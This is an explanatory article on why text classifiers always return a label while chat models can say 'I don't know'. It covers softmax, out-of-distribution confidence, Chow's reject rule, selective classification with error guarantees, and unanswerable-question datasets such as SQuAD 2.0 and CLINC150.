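# Why classifiers always answer and chat models sometimes say "I don't know"

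## What do "classifier", "chat model" and "abstention" mean?

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories its designers chose in advance, such as spam and not spam. A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that writes replies to what a user types. Researchers call withholding an answer *abstention*. It is often the best output when an input has no good answer or the system can't supply one. An ordinary classifier never abstains, but a chat model sometimes does. Chat models also answer many questions on which they should abstain.

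Suppose a shop uses a classifier to send customers' messages to one of three teams: billing, delivery or returns. Someone types "What is the capital of Peru?" The classifier returns one of its three labels, perhaps "delivery", because those are its only possible outputs. Asked the same question, a chat model replies "Lima". Next, someone asks both systems what year Marguerite Oldacre-Finch, a cartographer who never existed, died. The classifier again returns one of its labels. The chat model might reply that it has no information about this person, or it might give a year as fluently as it gave "Lima".

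The comparison is a little unfair because the classifier was built to choose which team should get a message, not to answer geography questions. For both messages, the right choice is "none of them". The Peru question is easy for the chat model, which should abstain only on the question about the cartographer.

### Two meanings of "generative"

Calling classifiers "discriminative" and chat models "generative", as people often do, only partly explains the difference between them, even if both words are used in their strict statistical sense.

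Lecture slides from Wellesley College define text classification as taking a document and a fixed set of classes and returning one predicted class, or label. A *discriminative classifier* estimates the probability of each label $y$ given the text $x$, written $P(y \mid x)$, and returns the most probable label. Training uses texts that people have already labelled and adjusts the model to put as much probability as possible on the correct labels.

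A *generative classifier*, in the statistical sense, models the texts as well as the labels. Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks*, built classifiers of both kinds. Their generative one learns how common each label is, $p(y)$, and how probable a given text is among texts with that label, $p(x \mid y)$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the label:

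$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\,p(y')}$$

The Wellesley slides illustrate the contrast with pictures of cats and dogs. A generative classifier has one model of what cat pictures contain (whiskers, ears, eyes) and another for dogs, and it checks which model fits a new picture better. A discriminative classifier might tell the two apart just by the collars that the dogs wear in its training pictures.

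A model of the inputs could detect an input unlike anything in its training data, but the usual rule for choosing a label discards that information. Suppose the shop has a generative classifier, its three labels are equally common, and it gives the Peru question a probability of $10^{-12}$ among delivery messages, $10^{-13}$ among billing messages and $10^{-13}$ among returns messages. Suppose also that all three probabilities are far below what a real customer message of that length would get. Bayes' rule only compares the three numbers with each other, so the classifier returns "delivery" with a probability of 10/12, or 83%.

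The same holds for classifiers built from modern language models. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-style model on texts with the label written in front. To classify a new text, they ran the model once for each candidate label and chose the label that made the text most probable. This is a generative classifier in the strict sense. It has the same kind of architecture as a chat model, but it always returns a label from a fixed list. They also compared this approach with discriminative classifiers. With twelve-layer networks, the GPT-style model classified better when labelled examples were scarce, while with one-layer networks, only the discriminative model kept improving as examples were added.

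In everyday use "generative" means something looser, namely that the model writes free text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, show how little it takes to get there. A *language model* is a system that gives every possible next word a probability, given the words so far. After "so long and thanks for", their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Pick a word according to these probabilities, add it to the text, run the model again on the longer text, and repeat. The loop turns a predictor into a writer. (The units are really *tokens*, which are words or parts of words.)

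Each pass through the loop is a classification, with the vocabulary as the list of labels. Course notes from Calvin University describe it as one in which a neural network processes the context and computes a score, called a *logit*, for each item in the vocabulary. A function called *softmax* then turns the logits into positive probabilities that sum to one. The discriminative classifier of Kasa and colleagues also ends in a softmax. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) treats training as classification too, but with "soft" labels, meaning that the label for a context is the spread of words that followed it in the training text rather than a single correct word.

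The loop also always returns a token. The program takes either the highest-scoring token or a random draw from the softmax probabilities, as *Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes. Even the end of a reply is normally a special token with a logit like any other.

So the difference must lie in which outputs exist and how people interpret them. The shop's classifier has three outputs, and none of them means "none of these". A language model usually has no special token for abstaining either, but its tokens can spell out "I don't know", which readers take as an abstention. The statistical vocabulary does not capture this difference, because a chat model also gives probabilities to replies given a prompt, which is $P(y \mid x)$ again, with a far larger set of possible $y$.

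### How a base model becomes a chat model

Whether a model produces the words "I don't know" at the right moment depends on its training, which goes through several stages.

In the first stage, *pretraining*, a network learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text, and acquires most of its knowledge of language and the world. The result is a *base model*, which continues the text it is given rather than answering it (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base received the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave Bush's name and dates in office and stopped.

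A base model can still answer a question if an answer is the likely continuation of the text. Jurafsky and Martin use the prompt "Q: Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:", after which "Charles" and then "Darwin" are very probable because the training text contains many lists of questions with answers.

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the base model to imitate example responses to instructions, still by predicting the next token. *Preference training* uses judgements of which of two responses is better, so it works on whole responses. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model learns to predict people's judgements and scores the responses. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program checks the final answer, such as the result of a maths problem, and the model is rewarded if it is correct. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes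 this method as replacing RLHF's learned scoring model with a fixed, rule-based checker.

A model that has learned in this way to follow instructions and converse is a *chat model*, also called an instruction-tuned model. Developers train these models in different ways. According to Lambert, the early standard recipe, which OpenAI's InstructGPT established in 2022, used about 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, followed by RLHF. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million examples, then about a million preference pairs, then verifiable rewards on roughly 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1's training returned to supervised fine-tuning after a long run of verifiable rewards, and by 2026 the leading models went through many rounds of training. Because chat models have such different training histories, we have no reason to expect them all to decline to answer equally often.

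### Abstention, refusal and hedging

*Know Your Limits*, a research survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as "the refusal to answer a query" and treats it as a matter of degree. A reply of only "I don't know" is full abstention. *Partial abstention* mixes declining with answering, as in "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." An abstaining reply may offer no help, dispute the question, set out several views without choosing one, add a warning, or cite a lack of knowledge. The survey classes ignoring the question or answering a different one as a failure to follow instructions, not as abstention.

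They trace abstention to the query, the model's knowledge and human values. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, wrote pairs of prompts that isolate each source. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, and adding "2006" before "film" fixes it. A question about who wrote the invented novel *Starlight Reverie* goes beyond the model's knowledge, and its answerable counterpart asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. The pair for human values contrasts a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock with a request for one on drafting a weekly meal plan.

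The invented cartographer is hard to place in this scheme. Itai and colleagues put invented things under the model's knowledge, but Wen and colleagues count questions that no human or model could answer as problems with the query, and nobody could give the year of her death. The ideal reply about an invented person is something like "there seems to be no such person", while for a real but obscure person it is "I don't know". The survey's example of the second kind is a question about the occupation of Christoph Schlingensief, a German film and theatre director. A model trained on little or no text about either name may have trouble telling which reply is right.

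Wen and colleagues also write the decision as a formula. The query gets a score $a$ for how answerable it is, the response gets a score $c$ for the model's confidence in it, and a score $h$ measures how well the query and response fit human values. All three run from 0 to 1. If any score is 0, the system abstains fully, and if all are 1, it answers. Otherwise, it abstains partially, to a degree set by the designer's rule for combining the scores. The formula describes an idealised system, and an actual chat model need not compute anything like these scores before it starts its reply.

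Human values are the odd one out among the three sources. A model that declines to write the lock-picking tutorial may well have all the information it needs. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, therefore separate *safety refusal*, where answering would be unsafe, from "epistemic abstention", where the model has no sufficient basis for a reliable answer. Only the epistemic kind bears on the comparison with a classifier that labels a question about Peru, and it is clearer to reserve the word *abstention* for it: withholding a definite answer because the model lacks the knowledge or because the question cannot have one. (A few of the survey's human-values cases fit neither box. "Can you promise to keep my secrets?" is harmless, and the trouble is that it treats a program as a person.)

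A *hedged* reply, such as "She probably died in 1891", expresses doubt but still gives a year that a reader can look up and mark wrong. Wen and colleagues include expressions of uncertainty in their spectrum of abstention. For measurement, though, it helps to ask whether a reply contains a definite answer, and a hedged reply does. Some replies both decline and answer. In Lim and colleagues' experiments, many replies rejected a question's premise and then stated a concrete value anyway. They had the language model that graded the replies judge separately whether each one abstained and whether it attempted an answer.

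### Two kinds of mistake

A model can go wrong by declining too much or too little. *False abstention* is declining a question that the model could have answered correctly or that has a valid answer. *False commitment* is giving a definite answer to a question on which the model should have abstained. Take a made-up test of 100 questions, 80 with an answer and 20 without:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
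|---|---|---|---|
| 80 answerable questions | 60 | 12 | 8 |
| 20 unanswerable questions | – | 5 | 15 |

*Coverage* is the share of questions the model answers, here 77%. *Selective risk* is the error rate among those answers, here 17 out of 77, or 22%. The 8 are false abstentions, and the 5 are false commitments.

The model arguably should have abstained on the 12 answerable questions it got wrong. The survey by Wen and colleagues includes such questions in its formula for abstention recall, the share of cases calling for abstention in which the model does abstain. By that formula, the model abstained in 15 of 32 cases, or 47%. Without the 12 wrong answers, it would be 15 of 20, or 75%. Two papers can therefore report very different figures for the same behaviour, depending on whether they include wrong answers to answerable questions.

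Declining at the right moments is easier if a model's confidence matches how often it is right. This match is called *calibration*. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are correct. A designer can then set a confidence threshold below which the system declines.

The shop's classifier, as built, has no such threshold, so both entries in its abstention column would be zero. Its coverage is 100% whatever users type. It never makes a false abstention, but its labels for Peru and for the cartographer are both false commitments.

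## Why does a classifier return a label for every input?

The shop's classifier labels every input because of the last few steps of its computation, which most neural text classifiers share. For example, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained BERT, a widely used network from Google, on Wikipedia and a collection of books, mainly by hiding some of the words and having the network predict them. They then turned it into a classifier by adding one layer and training it further on labelled examples.

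### From a message to a label

Suppose the shop's classifier is a BERT model with such a layer. It splits a message into tokens and puts a special classification token in front. BERT then computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, based on that token and all the others. The classifier keeps only the special token's vector, $h$, as a summary of the whole message. In the smaller of the two original BERT models, $h$ has 768 numbers.

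The added layer, or *classification head*, has a weight vector $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each label $k$. It computes one logit per label:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the classifier returns the label with the largest one, an operation called *argmax*:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_k \, p_k$$

All of this takes a single pass through the network, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes. With three labels, the head has only 2,307 parameters, compared with about 110 million in the rest of BERT.

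For the question about the capital of Peru, suppose the head computes logits of 1.2 for delivery, 0.4 for billing and −0.3 for returns. Raising $e$ to these powers gives 3.32, 1.49 and 0.74, which add up to 5.55. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.60, 0.27 and 0.13, so the classifier returns "delivery".

Each of these steps always produces a result. Every logit is an ordinary number, $e$ to the power of any number is positive, and a finite list of numbers always has a largest. (If two labels tie, the code picks one, usually the first.) So even a string of random letters gets a label, as does an empty message, because the input still contains the special token.

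The list of labels is also fixed once training ends. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) reports that a classifier trained to recognise what users of one app want scores 0% on an app with a new set of labels. It has no outputs for the new labels, so it has to be retrained on new labelled examples.

### What softmax throws away

Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit changes nothing, because the constant cancels:

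$$\frac{e^{z_k + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^c \, e^{z_k}}{e^c \sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_k$$

Subtracting 10 from each of the Peru logits, for example, gives −8.8, −9.6 and −10.3. The probabilities are still 0.60, 0.27 and 0.13, even though the new logits could be read as very weak evidence for all three labels. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Delivery leads billing by 0.8 in both cases, so it is $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2, times as probable.

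A person sorting the shop's messages could think there is a 5% chance that this one belongs to any of the three teams. Softmax can't represent that, because its probabilities for the three labels must sum to one, so the largest is always at least a third.

The highest probability can be far above a third for an irrelevant message. Suppose someone asks the shop "How do I track a deer after heavy rain?" and the logits are 4 for delivery, 0.5 for billing and 0 for returns. The probabilities are then about 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. This could easily happen if the word "track" appeared almost only in delivery messages during training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with pictures, in which a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently mislabel an aeroplane that happens to have a feature that separates cats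 from dogs. The shop's classifier was trained only to tell delivery, billing and returns messages apart, so it never had to learn the difference between parcels and deer.

### Every training example has an answer

The usual measure of error in training is the *cross-entropy loss*, which for one example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label $y$:

$$L = -\log p_y$$

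For example, the training message "My parcel hasn't arrived" has the label "delivery". If the classifier gives delivery a probability of 0.60, the loss is 0.51. At 0.95, the loss is 0.05. If it gives each of the three labels a probability of one third, the loss is 1.10, so the classifier does worse by spreading its probability evenly than by favoring the correct label.

Training adjusts the network to reduce this loss. Each example pushes the correct label's logit up in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and pushes every other logit down in proportion to that label's probability. With probabilities of 0.60 for delivery, the correct label, 0.27 for billing and 0.13 for returns, the pushes are +0.40, −0.27 and −0.13. The loss would reach zero only at a probability of exactly 1, which would take an infinite gap between the logits. So training keeps pushing the logits apart, even on messages that the classifier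 already labels correctly, until the developers stop it.

The training data has no "none of these" cases, so training never pushes the classifier toward that answer. Developers train it as if every text it receives will belong to one of the known categories, which Yang, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2026) call the *closed-set* assumption in *Adapting Feature Attenuation to NLP*.

The standard test data long reflected this assumption. In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) looked at seven earlier collections of short user queries and found none that included queries outside the label list. They built a collection with 150 kinds of request, such as transferring money or asking for a joke, and added 1,200 queries that fit none of them, such as "how are my sports teams doing". Real users will send many such queries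 because few people know exactly which requests a system supports.

Classifiers are also usually scored in a way that doesn't reward blank answers. Most of the tasks on which Devlin's team tested BERT use accuracy, the share of test examples that get the correct label. A blank would count as wrong, while a guess has some chance of being right, so when every test example has a correct label, a classifier can never gain accuracy by leaving one unlabeled.

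The loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so a constant added to every logit leaves it unchanged too. Training therefore has no direct reason to make the overall level of the logits high for familiar inputs and low for strange ones. In practice the level often carries some information anyway. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, measured it with a score that keeps what softmax cancels:

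$$\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

For the Peru question this score is 1.71, and subtracting 10 from every logit lowers it to −8.29. Liu and colleagues gave two pictures to a classifier trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles. One showed something from those categories, and the other showed a house number. The top softmax probabilities were almost the same, 1.0 and 0.99, but the scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

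Results on text are mixed. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) found that this score separates familiar from unfamiliar user requests better than softmax probabilities do. Yang and colleagues found the opposite when they trained BERT on research paper abstracts from 132 subject areas and tested it on those subjects plus 44 new ones. On a measure of accuracy across known and unknown subjects, this score achieved 0.17, compared with 0.32 for the top softmax probability. Both results are poor, and Yang and colleagues suspect that BERT was too weak for so many similar categories.

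### How confident are classifiers on unfamiliar inputs?

The simplest way to look for unfamiliar inputs is to check the top softmax probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed this check as a baseline for better methods to beat, but found that the probability is misleading as a measure of confidence. When given random noise, a classifier of handwritten digits returned a digit with an average probability of 91%.

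They also trained small networks to sort newsgroup posts and Reuters news stories by subject, and left some subjects out of training. The classifiers then had to label texts on the missing subjects:

| Subjects in training | Subjects left out | Average top probability on left-out subjects | Top probability if all labels were equal | Chance that a familiar text has the higher top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
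| 15 newsgroups | 5 | 65% | 7% | 75% |
| 6 Reuters subjects | 2 | 72% | 17% | 92% |
| 40 Reuters subjects | 12 | 47% | 2.5% | 95% |

The last column shows how often a randomly chosen familiar text got a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so a useless score would get 50%. The classifiers were much too confident about subjects absent from their training data, but they were usually even more confident about familiar ones. A probability of 65% therefore means little by itself, but comparing it with the probabilities for other inputs can help identify unfamiliar ones.

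*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) examines why this method works in image classifiers even though they aren't trained for it. A deep network learns to pick out features that separate its classes and to filter out the rest. Most unfamiliar pictures lack those features, or have them in odd combinations, so they produce weaker signals in the final layer, which lead to smaller gaps between the logits and a lower top probability. The method failed mainly because some unfamiliar pictures looked like training pictures by the time they reached the final layer, which is how it would fail on the deer question.

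Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a classifier can also be wrongly confident about inputs far from those it was trained on. The theorem applies to networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

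Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$, so that it moves outward in a straight line. Because the regions are finite in number and convex, it eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, each logit has the form

$$z_k = \alpha \,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for that region. Unless two labels tie for the largest value of $v_k \cdot x$, the gap between the top logit and all the others grows without limit as $\alpha$ grows. The top probability therefore approaches 1, however little the input resembles anything in the training data.

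The theorem covers networks with ReLU or its close variant, leaky ReLU. It requires that no two labels have identical weights $v_k$ in any region, which is almost always true of a trained network, and it then holds for almost every direction $x$. Most importantly, it assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem does not strictly apply to images. Hein and colleagues still tested it on images, scaling up random noise until their normally trained classifiers were 99.9% confident. The typical factor needed ranged from 1.5 for handwritten digits to 28 for house numbers. When they forced the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range, the classifiers were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of it.

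None of this applies directly to BERT, because a sentence can't be multiplied by ten and BERT uses a smooth relative of ReLU. BERT also uses *layer normalisation*, which rescales the numbers inside the network. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that in an idealised, infinitely wide network, a single layer of this kind keeps the expected output within a fixed bound, however extreme the input. In theory, this stops the logits from growing without limit. But bounded logits can still produce high confidence, since a lead of 3.5 was enough to give the deer question a probability of 95%.

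Softmax is only partly responsible for the runaway confidence. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, an older type whose logits all shrink toward zero far from the training examples. The softmax probabilities become nearly equal there, which is about as close to "I don't know" as softmax can get, but argmax still picks a label.

For text, Li and colleagues tested BART, a language network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They set a confidence cut-off that 95% of familiar sentence pairs passed, and more than 92% of the pairs in two other collections also passed. One of these collections poses the same task with the same three labels, so high confidence there may be reasonable. The result on the other is more worrying, because it pairs questions with sentences that may contain the answer, and BART's labels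 don't fit that task.

### Isn't a low probability already an "I don't know"?

The classifier's probability of only 0.60 for "delivery" could reasonably be read as doubt about Peru. The top probability is informative, as Hendrycks and Gimpel showed, and it still does well in recent tests. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026), a hosted model built for quick decisions gave a supported request a higher top probability than an unsupported one in about 92% of comparisons.

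But a low probability can reflect doubt about which label fits or doubt about whether any label fits. Consider the message "You charged me twice for a parcel that never came, so I'm sending the other one back." It concerns all three teams, and the classifier might reasonably give them 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. Its top probability is lower than the one for Peru, even though the shop built the system to handle this kind of message. Li and colleagues, who draw this distinction between the two kinds of doubt, tested image classifiers on familiar pictures that showed several objects and so had several correct labels. The classifiers' confidence barely distinguished these from unfamiliar pictures, getting only about 60% of comparisons right.

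Argmax also ignores how large the top probability is. It returns "delivery" whether the probability is 0.60 or 0.95, and the message goes to the delivery team either way. When a chat model writes "I don't know", the user reads those words, but the classifier's 0.60 is an intermediate number that has no effect unless someone writes a rule that uses it. If the shop sent every message with a top probability below 0.70 to a member of staff, the Peru question would go to a person, but the deer question would still go to the delivery team.

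## How can a classifier be built to decline?

The shop can make its classifier decline without retraining it by adding a rule for when to ignore the top label. C. K. Chow worked out the best such rule in papers from 1957 and 1970. The rule depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct label costs the shop nothing, a wrong label costs 1, and passing a message to a member of staff costs $c$, a number between 0 and 1. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, label $k$ is wrong with probability $1 - p_k$, so that is also the expected cost of returning it. The most probable label has the lowest expected cost. Declining costs $c$ whatever the message, so the classifier should answer only if

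$$1 - \max_k p_k < c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \max_k p_k > 1 - c$$

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule in this form for any number of labels. It also lets $c$ vary between inputs, so the shop could make declining more expensive for urgent messages. (Scoring rules for chat models can use the same threshold.)

If a misrouted message wastes ten minutes of staff time and routing one by hand takes three, $c$ is 0.3 and the classifier answers only when its top probability exceeds 0.70. It therefore declines the Peru question (top probability 0.60, expected loss 0.40) but answers the deer question (top probability 0.95, expected loss 0.05). The actual loss on the deer question is 1, because no label fits. Chow's rule can't detect this mistake because it assumes the probabilities are correct.

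The probabilities don't have to be exact, though. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the rule depends only on which side of the threshold the true probability is on. With $c = 0.2$, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A badly calibrated classifier can therefore decline at the right times, as long as its estimates fall on the same side of the threshold as the true probabilities.

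El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) note in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that Chow assumed the underlying probabilities were fully known. A single threshold is no longer the best choice when the probabilities are estimates with errors, according to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), which proposes a separate threshold for each label. If the shop's classifier were overconfident mainly about deliveries, the shop could require 0.97 for that label and keep 0.70 for the other two. The classifier would then decline to label the deer question, along with some genuine delivery messages.

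### Trading coverage for accuracy

It is often hard to put a number on $c$. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that must decide when to hand control back to the driver. Instead of setting $c$, a designer can choose an acceptable error rate and see how many inputs the classifier can answer without exceeding it.

El-Yaniv and Wiener call this *selective classification*. A selective classifier has two parts: $f$, which picks a label, and $g$, which equals 1 if the system should return that label and 0 if it should decline. Coverage and selective risk are then

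$$\phi = E[g(x)], \qquad R = \frac{E[\ell(f(x), y)\, g(x)]}{\phi}$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, and $E$ means the average over the inputs the system will meet. The usual choice for $g$ is a threshold on the top softmax probability. Here is how that might work on 100 made-up messages to the shop:

| Lowest top probability accepted | Messages labelled | Wrong labels | Selective risk | Total cost if $c = 0.3$ |
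|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20.0 |
| 0.50 | 92 | 14 | 15% | 16.4 |
| 0.70 | 80 | 8 | 10% | 14.0 |
| 0.85 | 60 | 3 | 5% | 15.0 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 1 | 2.5% | 19.0 |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 halves the error rate, but it sends 20 more messages to staff to avoid 5 errors. If each message sent to staff counts as 0.3 of an error, those 20 count as 6 errors, so 0.70 is the best of these thresholds, as Chow's rule predicts. A shop that cared more about errors could still choose 0.85.

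Only the order of the confidence scores affects this trade-off. Suppose the shop recalibrates its classifier so that every 0.95 becomes 0.80 and every 0.60 becomes 0.45. The deer question still ranks above the Peru question, and any threshold high enough to reject the deer question will also reject every message ranked below it. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) proves that order-preserving recalibration can't bring a selective classifier closer to the ideal one. The ideal classifier would accept all the inputs it gets right before any that it gets wrong.

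*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives five reasons a classifier can fall short of that ideal: some inputs are ambiguous, the model may be too weak, its confidence may rank inputs badly, the sample for setting the threshold may be small, and the data may change after deployment. A stronger model helps with the second problem, and a confidence score that uses more features of the input can help with the third. Another approach is to train one network both to label inputs and to decline them. *SelectiveNet* (2019) did this for a coverage the user sets in advance, and it had lower error than earlier methods at the same coverage.

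### What can a guarantee promise?

The 5% risk in the table comes from 3 errors in 60 messages, so the true rate could easily be higher. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm accounts for this uncertainty. The user supplies a trained network, labelled examples not used to train it, a target error rate, and a small probability $\delta$ that the guarantee will fail. The algorithm sorts the examples by top probability and searches for a threshold that keeps as many as possible while meeting the target.

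At each threshold it tries, it computes the highest true error rate $b$ that is still plausible given the errors it has counted. The calculation is simplest when there are none. If the true error rate were $b$, the chance of $m$ correct answers in a row would be $(1-b)^m$, so the bound is the solution of

$$(1 - b)^m = \delta$$

For 300 correct answers and $\delta = 0.05$, $b$ is about 1%. So even a perfect record on 300 messages supports only a claim that the error rate is below 1%. (The algorithm also divides $\delta$ among the thresholds it tries, which makes the bound a little looser.)

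Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on a network that sorted pictures into ten categories and got about 6.5% of them wrong when it answered every time. To guarantee at most 1% error with 99.9% confidence, the algorithm set a threshold at which the network answered 79% of new pictures and got 0.92% of those wrong. When the guaranteed limit was 5% error, the network answered 96%.

Guarantees can reduce coverage much more on text. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* tested a hosted decision model called Jev on user requests of 150 kinds. With an ordinary threshold aimed at 5% error, Jev answered 93% of supported requests and got 4.9% of those wrong. The researchers then used *Learn then Test* (2021), a method with the same kind of statistical bound, to guarantee at most 5% error with 90% confidence. Coverage fell to 53%, and the error rate was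 0.9%. On several harder social-science tasks, the models could answer at most 17% of items at 5% error even without a guarantee, except for two models that had seen one of the tasks in training.

These guarantees all assume that future inputs are independent draws from the same population as the labelled examples. If the shop sets its threshold using ordinary customer messages, the guarantee doesn't cover an influx of questions about deer. The guarantee also covers only the average error rate, so a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time overall could still get every message of some rare kind wrong.

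El-Yaniv and Wiener studied an even stricter goal, never making an error. They assumed that some rule in a known family labels every input correctly. The classifier declines an input whenever the rules that fit its training examples give it different labels. If the family is finite, coverage approaches 100% as training examples accumulate. But for linear classifiers, which form an infinite family, they showed that some data distributions force any method with this guarantee to decline everything.

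### When users ask something different

A threshold can fail when the questions change. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT on SQuAD, a large collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The system has to mark the words in the paragraph that answer the question. They tested it on a mix of half SQuAD questions and half questions from one of five other collections, such as trivia or questions about news stories.

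When its top probability was 0.6, BERT was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only about 45% of the time on unfamiliar questions. A single threshold therefore declined too few of the unfamiliar questions relative to the SQuAD ones. To keep accuracy at 80%, the system could answer only 48% of the questions in the mixture.

Kamath and colleagues trained a second, much smaller model to predict whether BERT's answer was right. Its inputs were BERT's five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. It was trained on questions from SQuAD and one other collection, and the test included questions from a third collection. For example, a model trained on SQuAD and news questions was tested on trivia questions.

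| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on BERT's top probability | 48% | 21% |
| Same, with the extra questions added to BERT's training | 52% | 23% |
| Second model, trained on SQuAD only | 54% | 27% |
| Second model, trained on SQuAD and the extra questions | 56% | 29% |
| Perfect ranking of BERT's answers | 75% | 67% |

The extra questions helped more when used to train the second model to predict BERT's errors than when used to train BERT to answer. The improvement was still small compared with what a perfect ranking would achieve. It also nearly disappeared when all the test questions came from one source, so the main difficulty is handling a mixture of sources.

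### A label that means "none of these"

Designers can also give a model an extra output for declining and train the model to use it. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) extended the SQuAD dataset to provide training data for this. Every question in the original version had an answer in its paragraph, so a system could do well by picking the phrase that looked most likely. For SQuAD 2.0, paid workers wrote 53,775 questions that the paragraphs don't answer. Each question had to be relevant to its paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it, then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The Act is the plausible wrong answer to the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?"

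The best system that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested scored 66.3 out of 100 on a measure that gives partial credit for answers that overlap the correct one. People scored 89.5, and a system that always declined would have scored 48.9. A similar system had scored 85.8 on the original SQuAD. When systems answered an unanswerable question, they gave the worker's plausible wrong answer about half the time.

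Later in 2018, Devlin and colleagues reached 83.1 with BERT. Their system learns two vectors, $S$ and $E$, for scoring where an answer starts and ends. If BERT's vectors for the tokens are $T_1, T_2, \ldots$, a phrase from token $i$ to token $j$ gets the score $S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j$. For questions without an answer, the training data marks the special classification token at the front as both the start and the end. With $C$ as that token's vector, the score for "no answer" is

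$$s_{\text{null}} = S \cdot C + E \cdot C$$

The system answers only if the best phrase scores higher than $s_{\text{null}} + \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold the researchers tuned on separate questions. Softmax still compares options only with each other, as in the shop's classifier, but one option now means "no answer", and it can score highest when the evidence for every phrase is weak.

This system has both a trained output and a threshold, as do the ones Rajpurkar and colleagues tested. They found that tuning a threshold worked slightly better than taking the highest-scoring option. This may be because about a third of the training questions were unanswerable, compared with about half of the test questions.

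The user requests collected by Larson and colleagues, usually known as CLINC150, allow a more direct comparison. In 2019, they trained BERT with a 151st label for unsupported requests, and compared it with a BERT that had only the 150 ordinary labels and a threshold. The last column shows what share of 1,000 unsupported requests each system caught:

| Method | Unsupported requests in training | Accuracy on supported requests | Unsupported requests caught |
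|---|---|---|---|
| 151st label | 100 | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Threshold | 0 | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| 151st label | 250 | 96.7% | 59.2% |

With few examples, the threshold did better, although Larson and colleagues also needed some unsupported requests to set it. The label did better with more examples, but these are expensive to collect, because only about 69% of the requests that workers wrote for this purpose were unsupported. The researchers also trained a separate BERT to filter out unsupported requests first. They tried adding 14,750 Wikipedia sentences as a cheaper source of examples to reject, but the filter still caught only 40.4% of unsupported requests. Encyclopedia sentences look so unlike requests to an assistant that they probably don't help a classifier much with borderline cases.

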